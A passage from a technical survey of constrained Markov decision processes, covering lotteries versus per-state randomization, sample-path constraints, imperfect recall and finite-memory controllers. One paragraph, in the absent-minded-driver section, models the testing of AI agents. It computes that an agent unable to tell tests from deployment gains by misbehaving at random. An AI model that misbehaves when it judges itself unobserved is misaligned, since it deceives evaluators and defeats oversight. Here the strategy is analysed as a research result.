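The same formula applies to the two-junction task with separate draws. For a vehicle that went fast at the first junction, the adjusted limit on the total cost is (0.5 − 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.25 = 1.25, which equals its expected total. When a plan uses the whole budget, the adjusted limit in each state equals the plan's expected cost there. The adjustment therefore explains why the plan is consistent, but it cannot be used to detect that a run is going badly.

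It also gives little help in finding the plan, because the limit in one state depends on what the agent does in the others. Ho and colleagues make this point about the cave. After a bad reading, an expected cost of 8 can be justified only by knowing that the rover would have incurred a cost of only 2 after a good one.

Chong and colleagues doubt that their reply would satisfy Haviv, because one could argue that a constraint should not depend on past events. They add their own example, in which the adjustment goes wrong. A person has a 1% chance of winning a lottery and may spend at most 30% of their time broke, on average. Someone who loses and lives carefully is broke 20% of the time. The adjusted limit on a winner's share of time broke is then (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2) / 0.01 = 10.2. A share of time cannot exceed 1, so the winner faces no limit, and the optimal plan is for them to squander everything.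 The adjustment allows this only because winning is so rare that what happens afterwards barely affects the average.

This is a serious problem for a safety limit, because a limit that can loosen in unlikely situations gives the least protection in the cases a designer may have thought about least.

Haviv's remedy is to apply the limit to each run with certainty instead of to the average. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) had already compared these two kinds of limit for long-run averages. A policy that meets a limit with certainty from the start also meets it from every state it can reach, so the limit never has to change. Under such a limit, the lottery winner could no longer squander the money. In Haviv's example, however, no policy can meet the limit with certainty, because half of all runs enter region 1, where the risk is 0.2 whatever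 the agent does.

Chong and colleagues therefore suggest that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions. The agent at y cannot influence region 1, so the limit of 0.125 should apply separately to regions 2 and 3. Action b then meets the limit and is optimal both from the start and from y. The table compares the proposals.

| How the limit of 0.125 applies | Choice at y | Expected risk from the start | Expected reward from the start |
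|---|---|---|---|
| To the average from the start, so the limit at y is 0.05 | a | 0.125 | 5 |
| To every run with certainty | no policy qualifies | – | – |
| Only to regions 2 and 3 | b | 0.15 | 10 |

The last proposal keeps the limit at y fixed by dropping the overall limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on what 0.125 is meant to limit. If it is the accident rate a city allows for a fleet of vehicles, accidents in region 1 count toward it even though no driver could have prevented them, so the vehicles at y have to be more careful to keep the fleet within that rate. If it is the most risk that any one passenger should face because of a driver's choice, both actions at y are within it, and accidents elsewhere are no reason to take the less rewarding road.

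## Long-run average costs in runs that never end

Some tasks have no natural end. A communication network may run for years, and its owner may care about the average cost per step, with no discount for costs that come later. The long-run average cost of a run is the limit, as T grows, of

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T

No finite stretch of the run affects this limit. A vehicle that incurs a cost of 1 on each of its first thousand steps and 0 afterwards has a long-run average cost of 0. The limit does not always exist. For example, if the vehicle goes fast for 1 step, slow for 2, fast for 4, slow for 8 and so on, its average cost keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Theorists therefore usually judge a cost by the highest level to which its average keeps returning, and a reward by the lowest.

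An expected constraint applies the budget b to the long-run average of the expected costs, where the expectation is over all sources of chance. A sample-path constraint requires the average cost of the run itself to be at most b with probability 1. In a finite episode, an agent that must keep every run within its budget gains nothing by randomizing. In an endless run, randomizing can help such an agent because random choices can average out completely within the run.

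### One recurrent class

Under a stationary policy, whether deterministic or randomized at each state, the states form a Markov chain. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting, every state included. States outside all recurrent classes are transient, meaning the chain eventually stops visiting them.

Suppose a policy has only one recurrent class. Pick any state in the class and cut the run into cycles, each starting with a visit to that state. The cycles are independent and have the same distribution, because the future depends only on the current state. By the law of large numbers, the average cost and average length of the cycles settle at their expected values. So with probability 1,

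long-run average cost = (expected cost of a cycle) / (expected length of a cycle)

For example, suppose a vehicle drives endless laps. Whenever its engine is cool, it goes fast with probability 1/10 and slow otherwise. A fast lap costs 1, and the vehicle must then spend the next lap cooling down. Slow and cooling laps cost nothing. From one choice to the next, the expected cost is 0.1 and the expected length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 laps. Almost every run therefore has an average cost of 0.1 / 1.1 = 1/11 per lap.

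A lottery can match this expected cost by drawing "always fast" with probability 2/11, since "always fast" costs 1 every two laps, or 0.5 on average, and "never fast" costs 0. But the lottery draws only once per run, as in the 100-visit example, so the average cost is 0.5 in 2/11 of runs and 0 in the rest. With a budget of 1/11, both methods meet the expected constraint, but only the per-state randomized policy meets the sample-path constraint.

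A decision problem is unichain if every deterministic policy has a single recurrent class. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, recalls that any unichain problem whose constraints can be met has an optimal stationary policy. A linear program finds the best long-run frequencies of state-action pairs, and the proportions within each state give the action probabilities, as in discounted problems. By the law of large numbers, this policy meets the budget in almost every run as well as on average. With bounded costs, any policy that meets the sample-path constraint also meets the expected constraint, so it cannot earn more. The two constraints therefore allow the same maximum reward in unichain problems, although some policies meet only the expected one.

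Ross (1989) proves in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* that a unichain problem with K constraints has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most K states. With one constraint, an optimal policy need not randomize at all if it can keep track of the past. Ross shows that a "round-robin" policy, which takes turns between actions like the earlier agent that took a risk on every tenth visit, is also optimal.

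It can be hard to tell whether a problem is unichain. Kallenberg notes that checking this is NP-complete in general.

### Several recurrent classes

Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives*, give a two-state example that we can turn into a problem with a budget. A vehicle starts on a fast road, where each step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. At any step, it can take a one-way exit to a slow road, where both are 0. The long-run average of its expected cost may not exceed 0.5.

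| Policy | Expected average reward and cost | Average cost of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Never exit | 1 | 1 |
| Exit with a fixed probability p > 0 at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery: never exit or exit at once, each with probability 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 in half of runs, 0 in the other half |

The probability that a vehicle in the second row is still on the fast road after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, which falls to zero for every positive p. Even with p = 0.001, the vehicle eventually leaves and incurs no cost after that. If p = 0, it never leaves and exceeds the budget. No stationary policy has an average cost between these extremes, so the best one within the budget earns 0, while the lottery earns 0.5.

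The lottery-to-policy formula fails here because the exit happens at most once in a run. The lottery's long-run frequencies are 0.5 for driving on the fast road, 0.5 for driving on the slow road and 0 for taking the exit. Dividing the exit's frequency by the total for the fast road gives an exit probability of 0 / 0.5 = 0, so the converted policy never takes the exit.

Discounting removes the difficulty because it makes early steps count toward the total. With γ = 0.99, exiting with a probability of about 0.0099 at each step gives half of the discounted weight to fast driving. The required probability shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1, and at 0 the long-run average cost jumps to 1.

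Kallenberg works out a case in which a stationary policy comes closer to the optimum. The agent starts in state 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. Only state 2 gives a reward, and the agent can never leave it. From state 1 the agent moves to state 2 or 3, and in state 3 it can stay or move to state 2. The agent should spend as much time as possible in state 2, up to an expected share of 1/2.

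A stationary policy that moves from state 1 to state 2 and always stays in state 3 achieves a share of 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. No other stationary policy within the limit does better, because any fixed chance of leaving state 3 would eventually bring every run to state 2. The optimal policy leaves state 3 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never afterwards. This adds 9/16 × 1/9 = 1/16, bringing the share to 1/2. A lottery that draws "always leave state 3" with probability 1/9 and "never leave it" with probability 8/9 has the same result.

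The agent can thus either draw a policy at the start or use action probabilities that change over time. Hordijk and Kallenberg's *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984) shows that the optimum in the general case is a randomized policy that changes over time, and gives an algorithm for finding it. Kallenberg later called this kind of algorithm unattractive in practice because it has to compute the long-run behavior of every deterministic policy. Feinberg's *Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards* (1994) proves that drawing a stationary policy at the start is optimal, even when some steps take longer than others.

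### Holding each run to the limit

On the one-way road, the lottery violates a sample-path constraint of 0.5 in half of all runs. Every run ends up on one road for good, so a policy that meets the constraint must leave the fast road with probability 1. This lowers the best reward from 0.5 to 0, but a stationary policy can now achieve the best reward with any fixed exit probability above 0.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan show that the same contrast holds in general. The two constraints are equivalent for some classes of problems but have different optimal policies in many others. There may be no optimal or even nearly optimal stationary policy under an expected constraint, whereas nearly optimal stationary policies exist under a sample-path constraint in every communicating problem (one where the agent can get from any state to any other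 by choosing suitable actions), provided that some policy meets the constraint. Ross and Varadarajan also give a linear-programming algorithm for finding these policies.

The road becomes communicating if we add a ramp back from the slow road. Suppose each change of road, in either direction, takes one step with a cost of 1 and no reward. A vehicle can then spend about half of its time on each road in every run. If it leaves the fast road with probability ε at each step, and returns at a rate that just uses up the budget, its average reward is

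0.5 × (1 − ε) / (1 + ε)

This is 0.490 for ε = 0.01 and 0.499 for ε = 0.001. A small enough ε brings it arbitrarily close to 0.5, but no stationary policy reaches 0.5, because with ε = 0 the vehicle would never change roads. A smaller ε also means longer stays, so a run takes longer to approach its average. With ε = 0.001, a vehicle stays on the fast road for about a thousand steps at a time.

*Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1991) drops the assumption that the problem is communicating. If at least one policy meets the constraint, then for every ε > 0 some stationary policy meets it and earns a reward within ε of the best possible. The proof splits the states into regions where the agent can circulate forever and transient states that it must eventually leave. Since every run settles in one of these regions, the agent only has to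 head for regions where it can meet the constraint and then circulate there at the right frequencies.

The condition that some policy must meet the constraint can rule out an entire problem. In Kallenberg's example, runs that start in state 2 stay there, so no policy can keep the share of time in state 2 below 1/2 in every run. The example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* has the same obstacle in region 1.

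Baykal-Gürsoy and Gürsoy (2007) show in *Semi-Markov Decision Processes* that similar results hold when steps have different lengths. They construct nearly optimal stationary policies for communicating problems and optimal ones for unichain problems.

### The operator's average and the user's connection

Brázdil and colleagues distinguish between an expectation objective, which concerns the average over runs, and a satisfaction objective, which concerns the probability that a run's long-run average reaches a target. Their example is a file server on which a user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2000 kB/s and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB/s. The expected speed is

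0.2 × 2000 + 0.8 × 20 = 416 kB/s

This number is useful to the server's administrator, who wants to know how much data the server transfers overall, but no user downloads at 416 kB/s. A user who needs at least 1500 kB/s cares about the 20% chance of getting it, and might buy priority access or wait until 3 a.m. to improve that chance.

An agent that must achieve several expected averages may need memory, as the one-way road shows. If each road has its own reward of 1 per step, drawing a road at the start achieves an expected average of 0.5 for both rewards. A stationary policy achieves either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so it cannot reach 0.4 for both. Brázdil and colleagues used this example to refute an earlier paper's claim that policies without memory could come arbitrarily close to any achievable averages.

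They prove that two memory states, or "modes", are always enough. In the first, the agent travels until it reaches a region where it may settle, then switches to the second with a suitable probability. In the second, it stays in that region and takes each action with the required frequency. Their linear program has a set of variables for each mode. The first set represents the journey and the probability of settling in each region, and the second represents the long-run frequencies there. On the one-way road, the first set includes the single exit that the frequencies leave out.

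A satisfaction objective has almost the opposite requirements. On the road with a return ramp, suppose the vehicle must have an average reward of at least 0.5 and an average cost of at most 0.5 in almost every run. It can drive one step on each road, then two on each, then three, and so on. After n rounds it has changed roads 2n times in about n² steps, so the share of time spent changing tends to zero and both averages tend to 0.5. But the vehicle must count without limit to follow this schedule. With finite memory, it would either keep changing roads at some positive rate, which wastes steps, or eventually stop changing.

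| Objective | To achieve the target exactly | To come arbitrarily close |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | two modes and randomization | memory and randomization may still be necessary |
| Satisfaction | may require infinite memory | a per-state randomized policy is enough |

For both objectives, Brázdil and colleagues give algorithms that decide in polynomial time whether an agent can achieve a given target.

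### Asking for both at once

An investor may want a high expected profit and a limit on the chance of a loss. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines the two objectives by maximizing an expected average while requiring a run's average to reach some level with a given probability. In one example, the investor's long-run average profit must be non-negative with probability at least 95%.

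Suppose a safe fund earns 1 per month. At any time, the investor can move all the money permanently into a venture that will earn 10 per month with probability 0.3 and lose 1 per month with probability 0.7. The venture's expected monthly profit is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3, but its 70% chance of a loss is far too high. If the investor makes one random choice at the start and picks the venture with probability 1/14, the chance of a loss is 0.7 / 14 = 5%, and the expected monthly profit is about 1.09.

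An investor who instead decided at random each month, with a fixed chance of moving, would be certain to end up in the venture. So a stationary policy that meets the requirement can earn only 1. Chatterjee and colleagues show more generally that with a single reward and a required probability below 1, the agent may need both memory and randomization. If the required probability is 1, a deterministic policy without memory is enough.

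With several rewards, the requirement can be joint or conjunctive. Under a joint requirement, a run succeeds only if it reaches every level. A conjunctive requirement sets a separate probability for each level, so different runs may reach different levels. Suppose again that each road has its own reward of 1 per step and that the exit is one-way. If a fair draw picks the road, each reward averages at least 0.8 in half of all runs, but no run reaches 0.8 for both. The draw therefore meets a conjunctive requirement of 50% for each reward but fails any joint requirement whose probability is above zero.

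Chatterjee and colleagues use a download service to show why an operator might want the conjunctive kind. Premium customers get an expected speed of 10 Mbps, with at least 5 Mbps on 95% of connections and at least 8 Mbps on 80%. The operator can rent extra servers to keep these promises and wants to maximize expected revenue minus the rent.

Their solution is a single linear program that splits the long-run frequencies according to which requirements a run will satisfy. For the premium service, it has separate frequencies for connections that will reach 8 Mbps, those that will reach only 5 Mbps and those that will reach neither. Because n requirements have 2ⁿ subsets, the program can grow exponentially with the number of conjunctive requirements. In the other cases they study, the running time is polynomial.

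### One draw for a sensor network

Sun and Pappas's *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (September 2026) applies an initial draw to a scheduling problem. Several sensors observe changing sources and share one channel to a receiver. In each time slot, a scheduler picks a source and a sensor to report on it, or leaves the channel idle. The goal is to minimize the average harm from acting on wrong estimates while limiting how often each sensor transmits and how often the channel is used.

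A deterministic policy can naturally have several recurrent classes here. If it never updates some source, the receiver's estimate of that source stays at its initial value forever, and each possible value belongs to a different class. The policy's long-run cost can then depend on where it starts. Sun and Pappas therefore define their lottery over pairs of a deterministic policy and one of its recurrent classes.

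An optimal schedule provably needs only one random draw, made at the first step. The scheduler draws a class paired with a policy, steers the system into that class and follows that policy from then on. It can always reach the class because the problem is communicating, and the steps it takes to get there do not affect the long-run average. With K sensors, the draw needs to include at most K + 1 pairs.

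Sun and Pappas tested a network with three sources and two sensors, where transmissions could fill at most half of the slots. The deterministic policies that minimized cost plus a fixed penalty per transmission transmitted in either more or less than half of the slots, so the optimal schedule had to randomize.

The budgets in this theorem limit expected costs. If one policy transmits in 40% of slots and another in 60%, an equal lottery between them meets a budget of 50%, but half of the networks that use it will transmit in 60% of slots forever. This may be acceptable if the budget limits total traffic over many networks. If the budget protects a sensor's battery, meeting it on average does not help the sensors that transmit in 60% of slots.

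Because the problem is communicating, a designer can avoid this by adding a small amount of randomness. Sun and Pappas describe a simple random policy that stays below all the budgets and gives every action a positive probability in every state. The designer can combine 99% of the lottery's long-run frequencies with 1% of this policy's and convert the result into a per-state randomized policy. All states then form one recurrent class, so almost every run meets the budgets. The average cost rises by 1% of the difference between the simple policy's cost and the optimum. However, a run may take a long time to approach its average if the network rarely switches between the original policies' classes.

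## When memory or observation is limited

So far, the agent has always known which state it was in. The lottery-to-policy formula relies on this because it sets separate action probabilities for each state, and an agent can't follow them if it can't tell the states apart. Kuhn's theorem also covers agents that see only part of the state, provided they remember everything they have observed and done, since perfect recall does not require perfect information, as Main and Randour note. But if an agent neither sees the state nor remembers its past, a lottery and fresh draws can each produce results that the other cannot.

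### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver who must leave a highway at the second exit to get home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

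The driver has only two deterministic policies, "always exit" and "always continue". They earn 0 and 1, so no lottery between them can earn more than 1 on average. If he instead draws afresh at each exit and continues with probability x, he gets home with probability x(1 − x) and reaches the motel with probability x². His expected payoff is

x² + 4x(1 − x) = 4x − 3x²

which is highest at x = 2/3.

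| Way of acting | First exit | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin at each exit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at each exit | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

To get home, the driver has to continue once and then exit, which neither deterministic policy does. The wait-or-leave problem had a similar gap, but a lottery could match the expected counts there, and it can't here. With x = 2/3, the driver continues 10/9 times and exits 5/9 times per trip on average. "Always continue" involves two continuations, so it would need a weight of 5/9 to match the expected number of continuations. "Always exit" would also need a weight of 5/9 to match the expected number of exits, and the two weights add up to more than 1. The lottery fails here because the driver's future depends on which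 exit he has reached, which he can't tell, whereas the wait-or-leave agent saw everything that mattered for its future.

Piccione and Rubinstein call a problem "absentminded" if an agent can face two decisions in one run that it cannot tell apart. Following Isbell (1957), they prove that randomizing at each decision can beat every deterministic policy only in such problems. If no decision point recurs, the agent can make all its draws in advance, and at least one of the resulting deterministic policies does at least as well as their average. This result applies to a single expected payoff, and with a cost budget, chance can help even without absentmindedness.

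The driver is best known for a puzzle about changing plans. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3 and then finds himself at an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so he should believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. If he reconsiders, and assumes that any new probability will apply at both exits, he does best to continue with probability 1/3. This raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, so he wants to abandon the plan although he has learned nothing unexpected.

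In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ but do not conflict. The conflict disappears if the driver can change only his current action and expects to follow the plan at the other exit. Continuing is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to deviate. Piccione and Rubinstein show that an optimal plan always passes this kind of test.

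A plan can pass the test without being optimal. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that passing only means no small change to the probabilities would help at first order. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, because it means finding the global maximum of a polynomial in the action probabilities. For the driver this polynomial is just 4x − 3x², but larger problems can have many variables. In the paper's experiments, a commercial solver that searches for the global optimum could finish only small problems, while local methods handled decision trees with millions of nodes. The local methods found the optimum in the listed cases where it was known. But on one random problem with 42,000 nodes, the best local method reached 0.65, while the solver's unfinished search reached 0.69.

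Tewolde and colleagues also use absentmindedness to model the testing of AI agents. A tester runs the agent in a simulation that it can't distinguish from the real world, and deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. In one example, the tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second test with the same probability. The agent earns 0 if it misbehaves in a test. Once deployed, it earns 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. Always misbehaving earns 2 on average and always behaving well earns 1, so choosing randomly between these two policies at the start earns at most 2 on average. An agent that randomizes afresh each time, behaving well with probability about 0.55, earns about 2.43 on average.

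### Two junctions that look alike

In other problems, forgetting makes fresh draws at each state worse than a single draw per episode. Suppose a vehicle passes two junctions that look alike. Turning left twice leads to a north bridge, turning right twice leads to a south bridge, and any other combination leads to a dead end. The vehicle earns 1 for reaching a bridge, but it may use each bridge in at most half of runs on average. A lottery that draws left-left or right-right, each with probability 1/2, meets both limits and reaches a bridge every time.

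A vehicle that keeps no record of its first turn and tosses a fair coin at each junction follows each of the four patterns a quarter of the time, so it reaches a bridge in only half of its runs. The best biased coin within the budgets does slightly better. It sends the vehicle left with probability 0.71, so the vehicle reaches the north bridge in half of its runs and the south bridge in about 9%.

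Even if the junctions looked different, a vehicle with no memory of its first turn could not match the lottery. Let p and q be the probabilities of turning left at the first and second junctions. Matching the lottery requires pq = 1/2 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives p + q = 1, so pq can't exceed 1/4. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) uses the same half-and-half lottery to show what goes wrong when a player does not realize which action she has taken.

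With either the fair coins or the lottery, the vehicle turns left half of the time at each junction, so any cost that depends on each turn separately has the same average. Whether the vehicle reaches the dead end, however, depends on the two turns together. If it could see which road it was on after the first turn, it would need only one coin toss, because it could then repeat its first choice.

Without perfect recall, drawing one policy per episode can produce behavior that randomizing at every state cannot, and the reverse is also true. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) credits this general result to Kuhn, and the driver and the vehicle are examples of it.

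It is debatable whether a forgetful agent should be allowed to use a lottery, since it has to remember which policy it drew. Tewolde and colleagues exclude lotteries from their model for this reason, and *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) makes the same objection. The answer depends on where the draw is stored. If an operator tosses a coin and installs one of two fixed programs before the vehicle leaves, the vehicle needs no memory on the road. Similarly, team members can toss a coin together in the morning and then act separately without communicating. Tewolde and colleagues note that such a team is equivalent to a single agent with imperfect recall, because no member knows what the others have seen.

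### Where chance can enter a finite memory

Most real controllers have some memory, but only a limited amount. Main and Randour represent them as Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a finite set of memory states and three parts:

- an initial memory state
- an action rule, which chooses an action from the current memory state and the current state of the task
- an update rule, which chooses the next memory state from the current memory state, the state of the task and the action.

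Three letters, each D (deterministic) or R (random), describe the initial memory, the action and the update, in that order.

| Class | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| DDD | follows one deterministic policy with finite memory |
| RDD | draws one of finitely many such policies at the start |
| DRD | draws an action afresh at each step |
| RRD | draws its initial memory, then draws actions afresh |
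| DDR | draws only its next memory state |
| RRR | draws all three |

Main and Randour compare the classes by the probability distributions they can produce over whole runs. In the diagram, each class can produce every distribution that the classes below it on the same line can, and some that they cannot.

```
        RRR = DRR = RDR
         |           |
        RRD          |
         |           |
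        DRD         DDR
         |           |
        RDD          |
         |           |
         +--- DDD ---+
```

With finite memory, Kuhn's theorem no longer holds, and fresh draws (DRD) are strictly more powerful than finite lotteries (RDD). The proof uses an agent that tosses a fair coin in every round to choose between actions a and b in a task with one state. Each sequence of k actions has probability 1/2ᵏ, so every endless sequence has probability zero. But each deterministic policy produces exactly one endless sequence in this task, so a lottery over n policies gives some sequence a probability of at least 1/n and cannot match the coin. Even over ten rounds, a lottery over 1,000 policies can't produce all 1,024 possible action sequences.

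In the other direction, a DRD machine can always copy a finite lottery. It keeps a list of the policies consistent with the run so far, and at each step it draws an action with the probabilities those policies imply. But the list can take up a lot of memory. In Main and Randour's example, the agent in effect thinks of a number from 1 to n. It is then asked "Is it k?" for randomly chosen values of k, possibly many times, and eventually asked for the number itself. An agent that draws its number at the start only has to remember that number, which takes n memory states. An agent that draws each answer afresh must remember every number it has ruled out so that it never contradicts itself, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 memory states. For n = 20, that is over a million states, compared with 20 for the lottery.

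Combining a random initial memory with random actions (RRD) can produce behavior that neither produces alone. Suppose a machine starts, with equal probability, in a memory state that chooses between a and b by a fair coin toss every round or in one that always plays b. However long the machine has played b, it may still play a next, yet half of all runs never contain a. A DRD machine can't reproduce this because it has finitely many memory states. If it always has some chance of playing a, that chance never falls below some fixed positive number, so it eventually plays a. The same difficulty arose with the vehicle's exit in the one-way road example.

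A DDR machine, which randomizes only its memory updates, can't randomize its first action, so it can't copy a lottery between "always a" and "always b". But Main and Randour construct a DDR machine that no RRD machine can copy. Each time it plays a, it might play a again later or might never do so. For an RRD machine to copy this, its past actions would always have to leave several memory states possible, including at least one that rules out a. Each time the machine played a, it would eliminate such a state. Deterministic updates can never increase the number of possible states, so the machine would eventually run out of them.

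The three classes at the top of the diagram are equally powerful because random updates can take over other draws. A DRR machine needs just one extra memory state to replace a random initial memory. An RDR machine draws its next action in advance and stores it as part of its memory. For example, suppose a policy chooses among actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) in state s, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in state t and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) in state u. The machine can draw one of four deterministic policies before each step:

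| Weight | Action in s | Action in t | Action in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The weights for each action add up to the right probability in every state. The product lottery would range over 18 policies, because it draws the three actions independently. The shorter list gives the right run probabilities only because the machine draws again at every step, since a single draw would make its choices in different states depend on each other.

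The whole diagram still holds for agents that see only part of the state, as long as they can see their own actions. The DRD machine that copies a lottery, for instance, needs its latest action as input to determine which policies are still possible. The vehicle lacked this information at the look-alike junctions.

### Is a lottery the simpler controller?

*Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) examines the common view that engineers should prefer controllers with little memory and no randomness, because they are easier to understand and cheaper to build. Memory and randomness can sometimes substitute for each other. Suppose a controller must visit each of two places infinitely often. A deterministic controller needs one bit of memory to alternate between them, but a controller that tosses a coin each time needs no memory and still visits both infinitely often with probability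 1. Drawing one memoryless deterministic policy at the start fails, because whichever policy is drawn always goes to the same place.

Randour also questions whether the number of memory states is a good measure of complexity. In one of his examples, a controller that must repeat an action N times before moving on needs N + 1 memory states as a Mealy machine, but a programmer would use a counter. A memoryless policy, on the other hand, can require an enormous table with no pattern. He discusses decision trees, programs and neural networks as other ways to represent a controller, and simplicity is measured differently for each.

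In the number-guessing example, the agent needs only 20 bits to record which of its million memory states it is in, one bit for each number it may have ruled out. The two forms still differ exponentially in size when written as Mealy machines.

### When only expected payoffs matter

Many of these differences disappear if the designer cares only about expected payoffs. A finite lottery can't copy a coin toss in every round, but it can match the coin's expected long-run share of a by drawing "always a" or "always b" with equal probability. As we saw, finite lotteries can match the expected values of any finite list of payoffs, provided those values are always finite. Main and Randour add that for many common objectives, including long-run averages, the policies in the lottery need only finite memory. An RDD machine, one of the weakest in the diagram, is then enough.

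In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, count the policies needed when the agent also doesn't know which of n environments it is in. The environment stays fixed during the run, and the agent wants the highest expected payoff it can guarantee in all n. Its policy may use everything it has observed and done, so the agent has perfect recall and the earlier failures do not arise.

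Some deterministic policy is optimal when there is only one environment, but the agent may need to randomize when there are two or more. In a one-step example with two environments, action b is best in the first and action a is best in the second. Choosing between a and b with a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.5. Choosing the same way between two other actions, c and d, guarantees 0.75, because both do reasonably well in each environment, although neither is the best action in either.

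Brice and colleagues prove that a lottery over at most n deterministic policies is always enough to achieve the best guarantee across n environments. Each policy has n expected payoffs, one per environment, so the earlier bound gives n + 1 policies. But the best guarantee can't lie strictly inside the region these policies span, because it would then be possible to raise all n payoffs at once. It lies on a face, where n policies suffice. A constrained optimum needs one fewer policy for the same reason.

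The reduction can be enormous. One of their test problems is a small version of RockSample, in which a robot looks for good rocks on a grid. It has 7 actions, 3 possible observations, a horizon of 4 steps and two environments. For this problem, their general limit is 7 to the power 81 deterministic policies in a mixture, or more than 10⁶⁸, but two are enough for the best guarantee.

The guarantee is an average over the random draw of a policy, and it requires that the choice of environment not depend on which policy is drawn. If an opponent could see the drawn policy before choosing the environment, the agent would be guaranteed only that policy's worst payoff.

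A lottery over a few policies can still be hard to compute and store, because each policy specifies an action for every possible history of observations. Brice and colleagues avoid writing out whole policies by working with the policies' expected payoffs. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even with a single known environment. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time. Their faster algorithm solved a problem with 574 states and 35 environments over 5 steps in about 13 minutes, but the longest horizon it managed in any test was 7 steps.

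## How learning algorithms produce each form

A linear program needs the transition probabilities and a table entry for every state-action pair. Learning algorithms that lack these usually set a penalty per unit of cost, find a good policy for that penalty, and then adjust the penalty. No fixed penalty singles out the right policy in the two-junction task, as we saw, but an algorithm that keeps adjusting the penalty can produce the right lottery if it keeps the policies from all its rounds.

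### A price on cost

This approach is called the primal-dual method, where "primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the price. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the best response to the current price λ, which is the policy with the highest expected reward minus λ times its expected cost. This is an unconstrained problem, so some deterministic policy solves it.
2. Measure the expected cost C of that policy.
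3. Change the price to λ + η(C − b), or to 0 if the result is negative. Here b is the budget and η is a small step size.

At the end, the method returns an ex ante lottery that gives each round's policy the same probability. In the two-junction task, the best response is fast-fast when the price is below 1 and slow-slow when it is above 1. The table starts from a price of 0, with η = 0.3.

| Round | Price | Best response | Expected cost | Next price |
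|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast-fast | 2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | fast-fast | 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | fast-fast | 2 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.35 | slow-slow | 0 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.20 | slow-slow | 0 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.05 | slow-slow | 0 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.90 | fast-fast | 2 | 1.35 |

From round 3 onward, one round of fast-fast alternates with three of slow-slow. Fast-fast exceeds the budget by 1.5 and slow-slow falls short of it by 0.5, so it takes three rounds of slow-slow to bring the price back down. The lottery therefore approaches 1/4 fast-fast and 3/4 slow-slow. The two extra rounds of fast-fast at the start matter less over time, so the lottery's expected cost falls from 0.529 after 102 rounds to 0.503 after 1,002.

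Each unit of cost above the budget raises the Lagrange multiplier by η, so after T rounds the average excess is the final multiplier divided by ηT, or less if the multiplier ever hit 0. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, any average excess must shrink toward zero.

The result is the all-or-none lottery, which has the widest spread of realized cost of all the schemes we compared earlier. The same price applies at both junctions, so going fast is worthwhile either at both or at neither. This outcome depends on the rewards. If going fast at the second junction earned only 0.8, the best response would be fast-slow for prices between 0.8 and 1. With small steps, the price would hover around 1 and the algorithm would switch between fast-slow, which costs 1, and slow-slow, which costs 0. Fast-fast would keep a small weight in the lottery because of the early rounds.

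### Algorithms that return a set of policies

The idea of returning several policies and drawing one per episode goes back at least to Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their algorithm finds a series of policies whose average behavior comes close to an expert's, and an agent can achieve this average by drawing one policy at the start of each episode.

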